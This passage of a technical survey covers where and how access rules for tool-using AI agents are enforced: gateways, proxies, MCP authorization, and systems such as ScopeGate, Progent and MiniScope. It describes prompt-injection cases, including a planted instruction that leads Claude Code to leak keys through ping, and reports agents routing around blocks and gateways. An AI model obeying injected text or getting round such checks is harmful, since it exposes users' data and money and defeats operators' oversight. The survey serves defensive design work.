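A rule can also fail because the enforcement point lacks a fact the rule depends on. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls and distinguishes two ways to express a restriction. A precondition requires a fact to be true before the call can run, for example that the user has confirmed the change. Without a recorded confirmation, the call is blocked. A forbid rule blocks the call when a fact is true, for example that an airline booking is in basic economy. If that fact is missing, the rule doesn't apply and the call goes through unnoticed.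 NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

Claude Code's documentation describes a similar problem. A deny rule for a named parameter doesn't match a call that omits the parameter, even if the rule matches any value. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applies here to a single condition.

### A payout call in ScopeGate

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checker, applies several of these checks in a fixed order. In the payout example, the model proposes a call to `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`, but the operator has verified only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

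| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | Result for the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the operator's policy lists the tool | Passes |
| Authorization | Whether each restricted argument has a value on its allowlist | Refused, because the account is not on the list |
| Money ceiling | For payments and refunds, whether the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | Not reached |
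| Idempotency | Where the policy requires it, whether the call comes with a trusted key that helps to prevent repeats | Not reached |
| Default deny | Whether the call has passed every stage without an error | The tool never runs |

The call fits the tool's schema, but ScopeGate rejects it because the account is not on the operator's allowlist. An injected instruction can change the account in the proposed call, but it cannot change the list as long as the operator keeps the list where the model can't write to it. ScopeGate would also reject the call if the model had proposed the attacker's account because of a flaw in its training, since its check does not depend on why the model proposed the account.

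The same rule would block a legitimate change to a new bank account until the operator added that account to the list. This seems acceptable for payouts, which rarely change destination, but it would work poorly for an agent that pays new suppliers every day.

Mellafe Zuvic's published procedure blocks any tool missing from the policy by default, but it accepts any value for an argument without an allowlist unless the money check covers that argument. The money check's ceiling applies to each call separately, and no stage adds up earlier payments.

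### What the bypass tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls that it should refuse, and it allowed none of them. Some calls disguised a forbidden value with changes of case, invisible characters or look-alike letters. Others used the wrong data type, altered the tool's name, supplied odd amounts or left out the idempotency key.

These tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which rejected a payment only if its amount was greater than the limit. Computers use a special value, "not a number" (NaN), for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether NaN is greater than another number returns "false". A payment of NaN therefore passed. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN. The fix confirms that an amount is valid instead of looking for excessive ones, much as NOMOS favors preconditions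 over forbid rules.

In another test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These samples are small. Even if the 29 attempts were independent samples of what an attacker might try, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. They were not independent, because one model produced them all in a single run. ScopeGate refused none of the ten legitimate calls, but that result is compatible with it wrongly blocking about a quarter of legitimate calls.

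Checking whether an account is on a list is simple, and a correct program will always refuse an unlisted one. The tests are therefore mainly useful for finding programming mistakes, and the NaN bug shows that such mistakes can survive in a few lines of code. The same person designed ScopeGate and wrote the 48 test cases, so the cases cover the mistakes that person thought of. Mellafe Zuvic says the results do not prove that a bypass is impossible, and lists timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents among the things still to test. The tests also assumed that the operator's list was correct. If an attacker's account were already on it, ScopeGate would approve the payout.

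### Shell commands

Rules on arguments work best when each argument has a limited meaning, as an account or issue number does. They work less well for a shell tool, because its main argument is a command, which can be an entire program.

Claude Code splits a compound command into parts, checks each part against its rules, and ignores certain wrappers that only run another command. Anthropic still warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "are fragile". For example, a rule that lets the download program `curl` reach only GitHub addresses can fail to match a legitimate command that has an option before the address, and it cannot check where a redirect leads. Deny rules have the same weakness, since a rule that blocks `git push` does not match the same operation written with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the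 program and recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is written.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code that exploited this kind of gap. The product required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly let `ping`, which tests network connections, run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs. The researchers count this as a failure of least privilege because the agent could use shell commands with unrestricted arguments at any time.

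Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, conclude that nobody can reliably predict the effects of a shell command, so their system checks them as the command runs. It labels data by who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source, and it tracks what each command reads. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows it or the user approves. It checks network requests before they leave, because data can't be recalled once a server has received it.

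In an example used to explain Flowsh, a user wants to compare a confidential design document with papers from the web. One paper contains an instruction to install a program that would send the document to an attacker. A permissive sandbox allows the attack, while a strict one blocks both the attack and the research. Flowsh lets the agent download and search the papers, and asks the user only about the suspicious program.

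Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh reduced the number of approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on 17 office-type tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. That loss is noticeable, but users may consider each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. The researchers cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

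### Database queries

Agents that answer questions from a database often write their own queries in SQL, the standard database language. *AgentNLQ* (2026) blocks queries containing any of nine kinds of statement that change the database, including `insert`, `delete` and `drop`. This rule is easy to state and suits an agent that should only read. But it doesn't limit what the agent may read, so it would allow a query for everyone's salary.

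A database can enforce finer limits itself. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends giving the agent a read-only role and using role-based control to restrict users to the data they may see. The enforcement point then doesn't have to infer what a query will do from its wording, because the database blocks any access the account hasn't been granted. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent's SQL queries need less sandboxing than its Python code, partly because SQL is more specialized and partly because databases have their own access rights.

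*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies the restriction while the model writes the query, to prevent it from writing one that breaks the policy. This covers only queries the model writes under that constraint, so queries from any other source still need a check at the database.

### Clicks in a browser

A browser agent has tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule could allow a click at position (246, 1023), but a click there might open an email on one page and delete it on another. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic gap between what people want to forbid and what the tool's arguments express. Shi and colleagues exclude such tools from Progent's current scope.

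Blocking a particular route doesn't help much. In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues prevented an agent from navigating directly to the site Hacker News, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

ceLLMate, a system by Meng and colleagues, applies rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites. Clicking a button that adds a login key to a GitLab account sends a request to a specific GitLab address, wherever the button is on the screen. A rule can refer to that request and its contents. For example, a rule could allow an Amazon checkout only if the total is below $50. Somebody has to identify which request is the checkout and which field contains the total. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to publish this information in an "agent sitemap", but few developers are obliged to do so.

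The rule then depends on that description being accurate. AC4A also depends on accurate descriptions, because it relies on each application to specify which permissions a call needs. Zhou and Zhang warn that a correctly enforced rule can still allow an unauthorized action if the description of the tool's effects is wrong or out of date. Their example is a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Every rule written for the old version still matches, so the enforcement point keeps approving the calls.

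## Where the check runs and what it must trust

A rule that limits an agent to issue 745 has no effect on calls that never reach the enforcement point. Published designs put the enforcement point in one of four places: a library inside the agent's process, a separate proxy on the same machine, a gateway that many agents share, or the server that provides the tool. The same rule could run in any of them, but the placement affects who holds the tool's credential and how a call could avoid the check.

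| Placement | Who usually holds the tool's credential | How a call could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | The agent's process | Other code in the process calls the tool directly or changes the library |
| Local proxy | The proxy, or the agent's process if nobody has moved the credential | The agent uses a built-in tool or connects to the tool directly |
| Central gateway | The gateway | The agent finds another route and a credential the tool accepts |
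| Tool server | The caller holds a token for the server, which holds any credentials for services behind it | The caller reaches the same data through another interface |

### A library in the agent's process

Progent can run as a library or as a proxy. In library mode, a developer adds it to the agent's code with a few lines. Shi and colleagues did this in LangChain with a middleware component and in OpenAI's Agents SDK with a wrapper around the code that defines the agent.

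When the model proposes a comment on issue 745, the orchestrator passes the call to the library, which is part of the same program. If the library allows the call, the orchestrator attaches the GitLab token and sends it. This arrangement can cover the agent's built-in tools, such as a shell, as well as tools on outside servers.

The drawback is that the token and the checker share a process with everything else the agent runs. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant text in whatever the agent reads but cannot change the agent's internals. Text can't rewrite a function, so a library is a reasonable defence against that attacker. But if a tool runs model-written code in the same process, a library is a poor defence, because that code, like a malicious add-on, could use the token directly or replace the checker.

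Proving the checker correct doesn't remove this problem. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization system whose core is written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The core examines each call before Python code runs the tool. The agent may request calls, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. Agenra enforces this restriction through object identity inside the Python process, which, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge, "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

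They also list what their claims depend on outside the proofs, including the Python code that translates policies and dispatches calls, the transport between Python and Lean, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Their formal results assume that all relevant actions pass through the monitor, one call at a time. The proofs show that the core decides correctly about the calls it receives, but the surrounding program has to deliver those calls and carry out its decisions.

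A library can meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze, but it is not tamper-proof against code in its own process. Anderson also requires that the monitor always be invoked, which holds for a library only if every path to a tool goes through it. An operator who wants to rely on the library being tamper-proof and always invoked has to examine the whole process.

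### Deciding in one place and enforcing in another

A check consists of deciding whether to allow a call and then carrying out the decision. Different programs can do these two jobs. AgentGuard, the attribute-based system by Luo and colleagues, divides them as follows:

1. A client inside the agent intercepts each tool call. Adding it takes about ten lines of code, and adapters exist for LangChain, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK.
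2. The client sends the call and its context over the network to a control server.
3. The server applies its rules and can also consult a language model or a person.
4. The client runs or blocks the call according to the server's answer.

The server can apply one set of policies to agents on several machines. If it runs on a separate machine, code in the agent's process can't edit the policies or erase the server's records just by changing that process's memory.

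However, enforcement still happens inside the agent. Code that controls the agent's process could skip the request to the server, ignore a refusal, or report a false role or trust level. Luo and colleagues describe AgentGuard as mandatory access control, but this holds only while the client is intact. Moving the decision to a server protects the policy, but a process that already holds the tool's credential can still use the tool without permission.

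Because the jobs are separate, the system must also ensure that the call the server approves is the call that runs. Otherwise, the orchestrator could change the issue number after the check and run a call the server never approved. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, has an adapter build the complete request, freeze it, submit it for authorization, and execute that same version. Agenra instead gives the agent references to stored values that cannot change, so the agent can't have a public summary approved and then send the private report.

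The enforcement point also needs a rule for when the server does not answer. Silverlock requires the shared control components to fail closed, so an outage blocks calls. Luo and colleagues do not specify what AgentGuard's client does if it loses contact with the server.

### A separate proxy on the same machine

A local proxy runs as its own process between the agent and its tools. In Progent's proxy mode, the user changes the addresses the agent uses for its model and MCP servers so the traffic goes to Progent first. The agent's code stays the same. Shi and colleagues used this mode with OpenHands, an existing agent product.

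The orchestrator sends the GitLab comment to the proxy as if the proxy were the tool server, and the proxy checks the call before forwarding it. If the GitLab token remains in the orchestrator's settings, any code in the agent's process can still use it to call GitLab directly. That code no longer has a credential once the user moves the token to the proxy and leaves no copy.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent's proxy mode cannot protect built-in tools that bypass MCP. The agents in the aiAuthZ tests avoided their gateway through the same gap. The evaluation of Progent with OpenHands provides little evidence about this gap, because Shi and colleagues had moved the benchmark's tools to MCP servers, where the proxy could check them. Library mode can cover built-in tools but requires changes to the agent's code.

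Running the proxy as a separate process protects its memory from ordinary faults in the orchestrator, but may not protect its files. If the agent has a shell under the proxy's user account, a command may be able to read the proxy's settings, stop the proxy or start the tool server without it. Local MCP servers often communicate with the agent through standard input and output instead of over a network. For these servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises implementations to take credentials from the environment, which usually means settings on the user's machine.

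Mehta and Agarwal (2026) raise a similar concern in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, based on Microsoft's experience with Azure SRE Agent, which can run code and reach production systems. They write that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". They also use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approvals, but assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing.

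A local proxy comes closer to a reference monitor if the agent runs under a different account or in a sandbox that cannot reach the proxy's files and process. The sandbox also has to block direct connections to the tools. The operator must trust the proxy, the operating system that separates it from the agent, and whoever configured the two. This is still more manageable than what the operator must trust with a library, because the orchestrator and its add-ons are not part of the check.

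### A central gateway

A gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and usually serves many agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach access policies to the gateway. Security staff can write these policies without changing the agent's code.

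AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes the gateway as the enforcement point and the policy feature as the rules engine. AgentGuard makes the same division, but AWS keeps both parts outside the agent. A tool call passes through three stages:

1. The agent presents an OAuth token to the gateway. An administrator configures which clients the gateway accepts and which audiences, meaning intended recipients, a token may name.
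2. The policy engine compares the call with the customer's rules. As in Progent, a call passes only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.
3. If the rules allow the call, the gateway uses a separate credential to reach the tool.

The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. They can refer to the OAuth token's information about the user, the tool's arguments, and conditions such as the time of day. A rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits refunds only if the username is "John" and the amount is below $500. The rule sets no minimum amount, so the refund service still needs to reject negative amounts.

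The agent never needs the tool's credential. A separate AWS service stores the credentials and tokens, and each tool connection has exactly one authentication configuration. Injected text therefore can't extract the credential, but it can still steer the agent into calls that the gateway's rules permit.

This arrangement can hide the user's identity from the tool. If the gateway calls GitLab with one service account, every request arrives under that account, whoever made it. AWS warns that when an application does not pass on the user's identity, the services behind it cannot apply that user's restrictions, and every call runs with the agent's permissions. The gateway then risks becoming a confused deputy. To prevent this, either the gateway's rules must take account of the user or the tool must receive credentials that identify the user.

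The gateway is closer to tamper-proof than a library or local proxy, because the agent can't reach its memory or files. It is less clear whether the gateway is small enough to analyze. Cedar is open source, but customers also have to trust the rest of AWS's service, the identity provider that issues tokens, and the administrators who configure both. A gateway that holds credentials for many tools is also an attractive target.

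Configuration can leave calls unchecked too. In AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode, the gateway records what the policy would decide but doesn't enforce it. AWS recommends this mode for testing new rules on live traffic, but if an operator forgets to turn on enforcement afterward, the policy won't block any calls.

The policy also covers only part of the MCP traffic. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the gateway evaluates policy for tools but not for MCP prompts (reusable templates) or MCP resources (data that a server offers for reading). The gateway allows all requests for prompts and resources, whatever the evaluation mode. A company that offers its payroll records as an MCP resource therefore can't rely on a Cedar rule to keep an agent from reading them.

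### Calls that go around the gateway

An article on the AWS Security Blog describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't bypass, and specifies that enforcement covers tool traffic routed through it. If the commenting agent also has a shell, and an old GitLab token remains in a configuration file, the agent could use the token to delete the project without going through the gateway.

A gateway is therefore effective only if the tool refuses calls that did not pass through it. GitLab has to accept direct calls from people's browsers, but it can refuse them from the agent. One way to arrange this is for the gateway to hold the only credential that GitLab accepts for the agent's work. An operator can also configure an internal tool to accept connections only from the gateway.

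The operator can also restrict the agent's outgoing connections. Silverlock argues that checking every tool call is useless if the agent can still open any connection to the internet. The Agent Access Model therefore enforces access at both the network and the harness, Silverlock's term for the runtime that handles an agent's tool calls.

The harness can distinguish reading from updating and can check argument values. The network can usually check only where a connection goes and how it is made, because encryption hides the rest. A network rule that allows connections to GitLab would therefore permit both posting a comment and deleting a project. But the rule also applies to programs the agent starts, whose connections may never pass through the harness.

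Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares financial records each night. A note in one record contains an instruction to send the full account history to an outside support service. By that point, the task's policy no longer permits contact with the service, so the harness rejects the tool call. If the agent tries to connect directly, the network blocks the connection. Silverlock presents this as an illustration of the design, not a test result.

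The two enforcement points are meant to fail independently, so that a fault in the harness does not also open the network. But they share the same task policy, so an error in it could affect both. The harness also holds the private key needed to use the agent's credential, so it is still part of the trusted computing base even though the model never receives that key. AWS's gateway removes more of the orchestrator from that base, provided the other routes are closed.

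The network controls around an agent do not cover what a remote tool server does after it receives a call. Silverlock treats such a server as a separate boundary with its own connections to other systems. A permitted call to a document server could cause that server to contact a site that the agent's network blocks.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes five maturity levels for an organization's controls. At level 1, the agent's own reasoning decides which calls are appropriate. Level 2 gives each agent an identity with limited permissions, level 3 sends tool traffic through the gateway, and level 4 adds Cedar policies. Controls on outgoing network connections first appear at level 5. An organization that follows this order could have detailed rules at the gateway while other routes remain open, although the limited identities from level 2 would restrict what agents can reach through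 them.

### Whose identity reaches the tool

Microsoft has a similar arrangement in Foundry, its service for building and running agents. Its Toolbox feature puts a set of tools behind one MCP address. According to Microsoft, the platform inserts the credentials, renews tokens and enforces company policy when the agent makes a call. The authentication type belongs to the connection between Foundry and the tool, and Microsoft (2026) says it is never set in the agent's code. Foundry also keeps each caller's tokens separate, so developers don't have to write a token cache that might use one person's token for another person's request.

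Microsoft's *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry* (2026), published in October, separates two questions that a single yes or no can hide. One is whether the agent may call the tool. The other is whether the resulting call may access a particular user's data. The answer to the latter depends partly on the identity that reaches the tool:

- A **shared project identity** suits agents in development that have the same temporary permissions.
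- A **dedicated agent identity** lets an administrator limit, investigate or revoke one agent without affecting the others.
- A **delegated user identity** lets the service behind the tool apply the signed-in user's permissions.

A delegated identity prevents the agent from reading data that the user can't read. It doesn't limit the agent to the task, so the operator still needs narrow permissions in the delegated token or a separate check on each tool call.

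Microsoft recommends writing down an agent's limits before connecting any tool. In its example, an agent that reviews invoices may read one approved invoice from one storage container. It may not list, upload, overwrite or delete anything, and is limited to 20 reads per run. Microsoft says a requirement is not yet enforceable if nobody can turn it into a role assignment, a tool schema or a runtime check.

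These limits need checks in different places. Whichever route an upload request takes, the storage service can refuse it because the agent's role doesn't permit uploads. The role allows reads from the container but doesn't limit their number, so the limit of 20 needs a runtime check that every read passes through. An agent that bypassed this check could read more than 20 times but still couldn't upload a file.

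In the same guidance, Microsoft warns about choosing credentials automatically. One of its Python components looks through several possible credentials, which is convenient on a developer's machine. In production, Microsoft tells developers to name the credential type so that the program doesn't unexpectedly select another one, which would be a small case of ambient authority.

### A check at the tool server

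The tool server is the last place to check a call before it takes effect. GitLab examines the credential on each request, whether it came from an orchestrator, a gateway or a shell command. A check at the tool server is therefore the most likely to meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. A caller could avoid it only through another interface to the same data, such as direct access to GitLab's database.

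The tool server is also outside the agent's control, but its permission check may be part of a large application. An agent with twenty tools may depend on twenty such applications from different suppliers, and the operator has to trust each one to check its calls correctly. Each server can also use only the information it receives. GitLab receives the identity of the account trying to post a comment, but not the user's request about issue 745.

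Developers can reduce the need for checks by making tools narrow. Microsoft advises against giving an agent a general tool such as `run_sql` when the job needs only `get_invoice`. Silverlock's finance agent posts its nightly summary with a tool that accepts only an identifier for a stored result. The result contains a status and numerical totals but no free text, and it always goes to the finance team's channel. An injected instruction therefore cannot use this tool to write account details into the message or change the recipient. Silverlock notes that information could still leak if the approved channel were compromised or the result's format allowed too much.

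### What MCP requires of a tool server

MCP's current authorization specification, dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. Servers that support authorization and communicate over HTTP should follow the specification, while local servers that use standard input and output should not.

If a client calls a protected MCP server without a token, the server returns an error and the location of the authorization server that issues tokens. The client requests a token from the authorization server and must name the MCP server that will receive it. After the user approves the request, the client must include the token in every HTTP request to the MCP server.

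The specification imposes these duties on an MCP server that supports authorization:

- It must validate the token and reject one that is invalid or has expired.
- It must verify that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it. Otherwise, someone could use a token meant for a calendar server at a GitLab server.
- It must not accept or pass on any other token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that if the server calls another service, it must use a separate token for that service.
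- When it decides whether a token grants enough access, it must recognize that a broad permission can include narrower ones.

The separate token means an MCP server doesn't forward the token it received, but it also gives the server authority of its own. If the server can reach every GitLab project, it must check that each caller may use the project named in the call. The specification addresses one form of this confused deputy problem, in which an MCP server acts as a proxy and uses a fixed client identity at an outside service. Such a server must get the user's consent for each new client that registers automatically before it sends the request to that service's authorization server.

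### What MCP leaves to the server

MCP tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`, but each server decides which scopes exist and which calls need them. A server may consider a call's arguments when it determines the required scopes, but the specification does not require this. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorization layer defines no policy for individual tools or their arguments.

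According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, the authorization server identifies the caller and the permissions it has been granted, and the tool server decides whether the token is valid for that server and whether its own policy allows the call.

Scopes can also accumulate. If a token lacks a needed scope, the server should return an error that lists the scopes the operation requires. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with both the scopes it requested before and the new ones. This saves the user from repeated approvals, but the token may keep growing as the agent moves between jobs. An injected instruction could also trigger a call that leads the client to request more authority. Silverlock's design limits this by refusing any scope beyond what the task was authorized to use when it began.

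A GitLab tool server could follow all these rules and still post the agent's comment on issue 746 when the task concerns issue 745. The token would be valid, intended for that server and sufficient for posting comments. To refuse the call, the server would need to know which issue the task concerns, and a scope that only permits commenting does not include that information.

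## Who writes the permissions and how they change during a task

The request to comment on issue 745 names the issue, but many requests don't contain the information a rule needs. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do, and who decides affects how well the permissions fit the task and how easily an attacker can influence them.

### Why the right permissions are hard to know beforehand

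In Progent's example of the to-do list from Alice, only Alice knows which tools the list requires until the agent opens the email. These might include a calendar, a payment service or a Slack account, and the operator has to permit all of them from the start for every such request to succeed. If the operator permits only the email search, the agent will have to stop once it has read the list.

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, writes that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents' flexibility, which makes them useful but tempts developers to grant broad access at the outset. It also points out that least privilege has to cover the data a tool returns and the authority an agent passes to other agents, as well as tools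 and arguments.

Some companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes", according to Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells products for containing security breaches (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

Even a well-understood task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorize each operation. To read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows writing, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither set of operations contains the other, so which permission grants less privilege depends on whether the operator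 worries more about changes or about exposure.

Xu found such ties in 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, and in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates describe the available permissions rather than how often agents encounter ties in practice.

### Operators, models and users

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
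|---|---|---|
| An operator, before deployment | Text the agent reads cannot change the rules | The operator cannot foresee what each task needs |
| A model, from the user's request | The rules fit the task without manual work | The model can make mistakes, and untrusted text can mislead it |
| The user, by confirming requests | The user knows what the task was meant to achieve | The user may approve without reading |

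A model can write permissions that are much narrower than standard OAuth scopes. PAuth, the system described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives permissions from the user's request and includes the specific values the task implies, which OAuth scopes leave out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that deriving permissions this way can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests for more than the user intended.

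*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that the work required and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce the sensitive or unused permissions it grants, but could make it leave out more of the required ones.

### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient request

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, give the calculation to an ordinary program and the final decision to the user. The system works with existing OAuth scopes, in five steps:

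1. Before any task, MiniScope reads each service's documentation to learn which scopes authorize which operations. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one above another if it permits everything the other does.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
4. If the set includes scopes the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow them always, for this session or once, or can refuse.
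5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential itself, so the agent never holds it.

The third step needs a solver because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy, and choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best combination. For each scope v, the solver sets x(v) to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it does not. It then minimizes

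Σ cost(v) · x(v)

while making sure that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it authorizes.

This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on the definition of cost. In the BigQuery example, defining cost as the number of operations covered would favor the permission that covers 286, even though it includes writing. Zhu and colleagues allow for other definitions and leave the choice to later work.

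They also gave five language models the same plans and scope tables and asked each for the minimal set of permissions. Three proprietary models matched the solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The proprietary models seldom chose too little access, except with Outlook's email and calendar, and more often chose too much. The solver's own answers were the standard, so no model could score higher than the solver. The models also date from 2025. In Xu's more recent test, six leading models picked a minimal grant from a list of sufficient ones in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

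Zhu and colleagues found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading emails, but it requested permissions that also allowed it to modify and delete them.

MiniScope's main weakness is that its solver finds the least authority the agent's plan needs, and that plan may not match what the user wants. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly finds that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. Only the user can recognize that the deletion was never part of the request. If the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for full access, MiniScope would not have prompted them.

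MiniScope also doesn't prevent misuse within a granted scope, such as sending a message to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues accept this because finer permissions would require asking the user more questions. They simulated three months of Gmail requests, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

### Progent's policy from step to step

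In the to-do example, Shi and colleagues label the successive policies that a model writes P1 to P5. P1 comes from the user's request, and each later policy reflects what the agent has just learned.

| Policy | New information | Change | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Allows only a search for Alice's email with the to-do list | As the first policy |
| P2 | The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Adds tools to read emails, look up the Slack account and post to Slack | After approval |
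| P3 | The user's Slack name is `alice` | Limits Slack posts to `alice` | Automatically |
| P4 | The recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox | None | Automatically |
| P5 | The refusal of the forwarding call | None | Automatically |

The model that updates the policy may detect the injected instruction and propose no change, which leaves P4 the same as P3. If the model follows the instruction and proposes adding `send_email`, the approver can still keep P4 the same by refusing.

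Progent also limits when the updating model reads untrusted text. After each call, the model uses only the user's request and the call to decide whether an update may be needed, and it reads the result only if so. This rules out updates after calls that return nothing useful, such as sending an email. It offers less protection after the agent reads an inbox, because the model then has good reason to look at the contents.

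The legitimate change from P1 to P2 resembles the attempted attack at P4 because in both cases text in an email leads a model to request another tool. Progent requires approval before either request takes effect, without determining which one the user would want.

### How Progent classifies an update

Shi and colleagues define A(P) as the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When Progent applies P to a call c, the result P(c) is either c itself or a refusal, so

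A(P) = {c | P(c) = c}

A proposed policy P' is a narrowing if A(P') ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allows every call P' allows. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. It treats any other update as an expansion, which requires approval, even if the update removes ten permissions and adds only one.

Progent compares the two sets of allowed calls with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. It cannot list the calls, because a rule that accepts any message text allows an unlimited number of them. For each tool, the solver looks for argument values that P' would allow and P would not. If it finds none for any tool, the update is a narrowing. It finds none for the update from P2 to P3, because P2 already allowed posts to `alice`. If an update adds `send_email`, P' allows calls to that tool that P did not, so the update is not a narrowing.

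The agent's permissions therefore form a shrinking sequence between approvals:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls everything the updating model proposes, because the solver compares only the two policies.

The property does not ensure a sound first policy. If a vague request leads the model to allow payments to anyone, later policies can keep that permission without approval. A narrowing can also be wrong. P2 allowed posts to every Slack user, so limiting them to the wrong user would still have counted as a narrowing.

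Monotonic confinement also doesn't make the approver careful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, and few attacks succeeded. This suggests that the model wrote good policies, but it isn't evidence for monotonic confinement, which restricts nothing when the approver accepts every expansion.

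No attack succeeded against Progent when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never grant unrestricted use of a payment tool and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. An ordinary user may do worse.

### Whether a model should write any of the policy

Mellafe Zuvic rejects model-written policies. In ScopeGate, the operator writes the lists and limits, which stay fixed for the whole conversation. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or during preparation before deployment. Mellafe Zuvic considers model-written policies circular because "the same injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the scope".

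This objection applies to Progent's updates. The model proposes P2 after reading Alice's email, and only the approver prevents a malicious email from changing the permissions in the same way. The objection is weaker for P1, because the model writes it from the user's request before reading anything an attacker could have changed. The model can still make mistakes then, but injected text can't cause them. Mellafe Zuvic's rule still excludes P1, along with any list that an operator drafts with a model's help.

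The case for Progent is that an operator could not have written P3, because nobody knew the user's Slack name until the agent looked it up. A fixed policy for all users of this email assistant would have to allow Slack posts to a long list of people, or to everyone. Excluding the model from writing policies could therefore leave the agent with more authority than a model-written policy would.

In *CapScope*, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts what the task will need before it sees any text from the code repository or any tool output. The program hosting the agent validates the prediction and uses it to limit the agent's permissions for the whole task. An attacker's text in the repository therefore can't influence the limit. This would not solve the problem of Alice's to-do list, where the needs become clear only after the agent reads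 something.

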